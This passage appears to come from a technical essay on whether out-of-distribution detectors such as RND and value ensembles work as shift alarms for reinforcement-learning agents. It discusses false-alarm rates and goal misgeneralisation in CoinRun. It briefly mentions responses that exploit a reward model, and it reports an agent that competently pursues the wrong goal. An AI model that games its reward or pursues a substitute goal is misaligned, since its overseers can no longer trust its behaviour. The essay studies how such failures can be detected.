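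*AP-OOD* (2026) studies how to detect unfamiliar text, such as a cooking recipe given to a news summariser. It reports better detection in summarisation and translation by using information from individual tokens. Averaging over a response, as Punjwani and Goldblum do for their RND bonus, could hide a local problem. If 20 tokens in a response of 1,000 are strange, they get only 2% of the weight in the average.

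Römer and colleagues train RND on the embeddings of a robot policy, and engineers could do the same with a reward model's features. A direct test would be to train RND on the reward model's training responses, score new responses at successive stages of RLHF, and check whether RND's error is high on the responses that the reward model overrates. Showing that RND can detect recipes among news articles would not be enough, because a response that exploits the reward model can be fluent and on topic.

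## Why can a good exploration bonus be a poor alarm?

A novelty score can rank many states wrongly and still help an agent explore, because the agent visits thousands of states and each visit corrects the score a little. An alarm has to be right about the current input, and training no longer corrects its networks' errors.

| | Exploration bonus | Shift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | The agent wastes some steps, and the score soon falls | The system stops for nothing, and operators may start to ignore it |
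| Score too low | The agent misses one opportunity among many | The system may cause harm without warning |
| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Large early in training | Often tiny |
| Networks behind the score | Keep training | Stay frozen |
| Response to a high score | Go there | Slow down, stop or call a person |

The contrast in costs is sharpest in simulation, where a wasted step costs only computing time. A real robot can break while exploring.

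### When shifted inputs are rare

Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is shifted, and a detector catches 95% of shifted steps with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 steps, the detector catches 95 of the 100 shifted steps, but it also raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 familiar steps. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

If half of the states an exploring agent reaches are new, the same detector is right in 95% of the cases it flags. It is equally accurate when used as an alarm, but familiar inputs are far more common there, so they trigger most of the alarms.

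The best current detectors have the same problem. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended their OOD-RL-Bench tests to fifteen detectors and six environments in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.958, had an average false-alarm rate of 12.8% at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. If 1 step in 1,000 were shifted, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

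AUROC can hide this weakness because it summarises all thresholds, while an alarm uses only one. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* notes that a better AUROC did not always come with the best error rate at a fixed threshold. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) suggests that disagreement scores may do especially badly at strict thresholds, which an alarm for rare events needs. It studies Bayesian neural networks, which, like ensembles, make several predictions with different weights. The usual measure of disagreement between these predictions, *mutual information*, appeared to have a long tail of extreme values, which made detection worse at strict thresholds.

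### Combining steps and responding cheaply

The best reply to the rare-event calculation is that an alarm can depend on several steps. If a shift lasts, the system can wait for three flagged steps in a row before raising an alarm. If errors on different steps were independent, the detector would flag three familiar steps in a row about once in 8,000 times, and three shifted steps in a row 86% of the time. About 87% of alarms would then be right, instead of 2%.

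Waiting for three flagged steps before raising an alarm may remove almost no false alarms, because errors on neighbouring steps are rarely independent. For example, if a car passes an unusual but harmless building for five seconds, the score may stay high throughout. Waiting also misses any shift that lasts only one or two steps.

Averaging a detector's score over time also delays the alarm. Mittag and colleagues averaged their detector's score over the last 20 steps, which raised its AUROC by 0.040 at a middle level of fault severity. But if a fault raises the score from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the 20-step average takes ten steps to reach the threshold. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 20 metres in that time.

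Another reply is that a false alarm matters little if the response disrupts little. In the example, the detector raises about 54 alarms for each shifted step it catches, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if catching a shifted step prevents more than 54 times the harm that one response causes. Slowing down briefly may meet that condition. Calling a person would be impractical, because at ten steps a second the detector would trigger a call about every two seconds.

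In the paper on OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues list three responses to a shift: deferring, intervening and switching to a safe controller. A system could combine them by slowing down at the first alarm and calling a person only if a second detector agrees. If the second detector is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so roughly one call in four would be justified. RND and a value ensemble may not suit this arrangement, because they miss the same shifts when they use similar wide networks.

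### A bonus fades, but an alarm must last

RND's bonus fades as training goes on, and Burda and colleagues describe the temporary rewards as stepping stones to nearby new states.

If a detector's predictor keeps training during use, it also learns to match the target on the shifted inputs. Suppose a smudge on a camera raises the squared distillation error to ten times the alarm threshold, and each update shrinks the difference between predictor and target by 10%. The squared error then falls by 19% per update, so the alarm stops after 11 updates although the smudge is still there. Engineers therefore have to freeze the predictor before using the detector.

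Freezing the detector is harder to justify when the agent keeps learning. *CoinRun* (2023), named after a platform game in which the agent has to collect a coin, describes an agent that kept learning on changed levels without any reward information there. It learned to pursue the coin, while a standard agent went past it. A detector frozen before this extra learning could still flag the changed levels after the agent had learned to handle them. But a detector that kept training would stop flagging them for the standard agent too, even though that agent still failed. The detector's familiarity with the levels and the agent's ability to handle them can change at different rates.

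The simplest solution is to update the policy and detector in versions. Engineers freeze both while collecting new data, review the data, then train a new policy and detector and set a new threshold on runs held out from training. This suits a warehouse robot that can wait for a monthly update, but not a system that has to adapt within minutes.

Such a system could run two detectors. One stays frozen on the original data, and the other trains only on episodes that a person or an automatic check has approved. If both scores are high, the situation is new. If only the frozen detector's score is high, conditions have changed since the original training, but reviewed experience covers them. This arrangement depends on the quality of the review, since approving a bad episode trains the second detector to give similar failures low scores.

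RND is easier to use as a frozen detector than bootstrapped DQN, because its two networks are separate from the policy and engineers can freeze them while the policy learns. In bootstrapped DQN, the same heads choose actions and supply the warning. A frozen copy of the heads would keep the warning stable, but it would measure disagreement about the value of actions under the old policy.

### Skulls and lasers

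Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, and that the agent had therefore seen them less often than safer ones.

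A monitor would treat a high error beside the skull as a reason to back away, but the same error attracted the agent because it earned a reward. The agent also had little reason to avoid dying, since its bonuses continued after "game over". This explanation is tentative because Burda and colleagues watched the agent's behaviour but did not measure how rare these states were.

In the example, the score was apparently high near danger, which is encouraging for detection, but this link depends on how the agent gathered its data. If an agent fell into lava 10,000 times early in training, an RND detector trained on all of its experience would give the lava's edge a low score, because the edge is familiar. The same detector could give a high score to a freshly painted wall, which is new but harmless.

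Training the detector only on successful runs, as with the robot monitors, solves the lava problem because a state that always led to failure counts as unfamiliar no matter how often the agent reached it. The detector can still raise a false alarm about the painted wall.

### Competent failure on familiar-looking levels

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in the CoinRun game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles and monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

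They argue that this may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A coin in the middle of a level is technically out-of-distribution, because training never produced one. But the changed levels contain the same kinds of objects as the originals, and the coin is small compared with the ordinary variation between levels. A value ensemble could easily miss the change. Every training reward came at the right-hand end, so all the heads could learn that moving right is valuable and agree as the agent passes the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and critic learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so disagreement among critics may be a poor guide to what the actor is pursuing.

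Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could recognise this situation and ask for help. At any step, the agent could let an expert trained on the changed levels choose its next action. They first used five measures of uncertainty in the agent's action probabilities. All five improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

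They then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what familiar observations look like. It did better, especially when its input was the policy's internal features instead of the raw image. Even with those features, it only matched an agent that asked for help equally often but at random moments. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came early enough for the expert to steer the agent towards the coin.

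To see what a better method could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the changed levels. The helper that received the raw image triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the policy's features triggered one in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the policy's features did not represent the coin.

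Neither RND nor a value ensemble was tested, but both would miss the coin if they relied on these features. RND on the raw image would receive the necessary pixels, but larger differences between levels could hide the coin's small effect. The successful helper had an advantage because it was trained on the shift it was supposed to find.

Disagreement can still be useful in CoinRun, where Kenton and colleagues' ensemble helped predict catastrophes a few steps ahead. But a catastrophe is a failure of ability, and the agent that ignores the coin shows no such failure.

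More varied training may work better than an alarm. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But someone must first suspect that the coin's position matters, and an alarm is most useful for changes that nobody suspected.

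A test called Detectron looks for such harmful changes rather than novelty. It trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model on new, unlabelled inputs while agreeing with it on familiar ones. If the critic disagrees unusually often, the training data did not determine how to treat the new inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes an improved version, which beat the original on heart-disease records with samples of 10, 20 and 50 patients.

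In principle, a critic for CoinRun could learn to head for the coin. It would then agree with the policy on every training level and disagree on the changed ones. But the test needs a batch of shifted inputs, so it cannot flag the first one.

### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Most detectors they consider use a classifier trained only on familiar categories. Such a detector can show that an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but neither means that the input comes from a different distribution.

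The classifier may never have learned the features that distinguish the new inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537.

Familiar inputs can also have uncertain labels. A photo of several objects may have several correct labels, so the classifier's prediction is uncertain even if the training data contains many similar photos. Scores based on label uncertainty separated such photos from out-of-distribution (OOD) images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

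Their third objection concerns epistemic uncertainty, so it applies directly to ensembles. A Bayesian model trained on unlimited familiar data becomes certain of its weights and has no epistemic uncertainty left, even though OOD inputs still exist. In a test with three image categories, detection got worse as the training data grew.

Finally, an input can be rare without being a sign of shift. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and shifted values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar than shifted. Ranking values by rarity gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them from low to high gives 0.92.

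Li and colleagues did not test RND, and their experiment on epistemic uncertainty used a different approximation from an ensemble. The objections apply unequally to the methods in question:

| Objection | Value ensemble | RND on raw inputs | RND on a policy's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features can omit the change | Yes | Mostly avoided | Yes |
| Uncertain answers raise the score | Partly, since noisy returns can spread the heads | No, since training uses no labels | No, for the same reason |
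| The score fades with more familiar data | Depends on the networks | Depends on the networks | Depends on the networks |
| Rare inputs need not be shifted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third objection is weaker for deep networks than Li and colleagues suggest. They trained a single linear layer on fixed features. Enough familiar data can determine every weight in such a layer, just as two points determine a line. A deep network can fit all the familiar data with many different sets of weights that give different answers elsewhere, so ensemble members can keep disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs however much familiar data they receive. The objection is more serious for small heads on shared features, which are closer to the linear case.

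Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports this collapse in epistemic uncertainty and suggests that it happens because a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each large network acted as the average of ten independent small ones, the variance between large networks would be a tenth of the variance between small ones. An engineer who replaced a small model with a large one but kept the old alarm threshold could miss most shifts. Kirsch also shows that splitting a large model into diverse parts can recover some of the lost uncertainty.

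The fourth objection is correct, but the alternative, calculating the chance that an input is shifted, is hard to use because an engineer has to know which inputs the shift would produce. Without that knowledge, one can assume that shifted inputs are spread evenly over the possible values, which makes ranking by rarity the best choice. This assumption is somewhat arbitrary, because values spread evenly on a linear scale are uneven on a logarithmic one. But any detector of an unknown shift has to make some assumption of this kind.

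A controller also may not need the answer that Li and colleagues want. If a robot meets a situation that its training hardly covered, caution can be sensible whether the world has changed or the situation was already possible but rare. RND on raw inputs comes fairly close to testing whether the training data contained anything similar.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A policy that works in slightly different lighting is better than one that stops whenever the lighting changes. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a classifier to be uncertain on a chosen set of outliers, its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories fell by more than 10%. Training ensemble members to disagree on chosen examples could have a similar effect, so engineers should measure performance under mild shifts as well as detection.

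### Ensembles and simple baselines on subtle shifts

Despite these objections, full ensembles are still good at detecting images unlike their training data. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026), an ensemble of five image classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.954 over seven out-of-distribution datasets. The energy score, calculated from one network's raw outputs, averaged 0.863.

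The advantage can be smaller in other settings. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained an ensemble of five models on intensive-care records and tested whether their disagreement could pick out newborns. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for a simple score based on the highest predicted probability. The result comes from one trained ensemble, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

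The same test shows why a large difference in average scores can mislead. The variance of the members' predictions was on average 2.72 times as high for newborns as for familiar patients, while mutual information was only 2.32 times as high. Yet variance had the slightly lower AUROC, 0.750, because its scores for the two groups overlapped more. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found a similar problem with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two collections of small photos. An ensemble's disagreement was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar collection, but its members also disagreed somewhat on familiar images.

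Isolating disagreement does not always improve detection. *Logit Disagreement* found that predictive entropy, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information, which measures disagreement alone. If epistemic uncertainty were the ideal signal, we would expect the reverse.

Ensembles that save compute by sharing weights can lose the advantage of full ensembles. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests a design whose members share most of their weights. The members' disagreement stayed near zero in every setting, while a full ensemble was best at separating familiar photos from images of house numbers. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* reports that disagreement between heads on a shared encoder appeared too weak to be useful. Bootstrapped DQN's original design also puts its heads on shared layers.

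In reinforcement learning, the latest results favour a carefully calibrated prediction model. Mittag and colleagues recommend a single network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The detector compares the prediction error with its normal value at that point in an episode, then averages the result over 20 steps. It was more accurate than the PEDM ensemble and took 1.7 microseconds to score a step, compared with 222 for the ensemble. A more elaborate version that also predicts backwards in time did not have a significantly higher AUROC.

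Much of the improvement came from the averaging. Giving the model access to the agent's actions added only 0.010 to the AUROC, though it had seemed to add 0.09 in an earlier pilot that compared scores from different parts of an episode. Such comparisons favor scores that merely rise with time, a problem that affected eight of the fifteen detectors.

No single baseline detector is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores for image classifiers. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between categories did best on images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to that data. The best choice also depended on how tightly the network grouped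 its training examples, which engineers can measure without any out-of-distribution data. Using these measurements to shortlist detectors for a new type of network reduced the average shortfall from the best detector by 55 to 80%, compared with always using the strongest fixed one. That figure assumes someone then picks the best detector on the shortlist, which requires examples of the shift.
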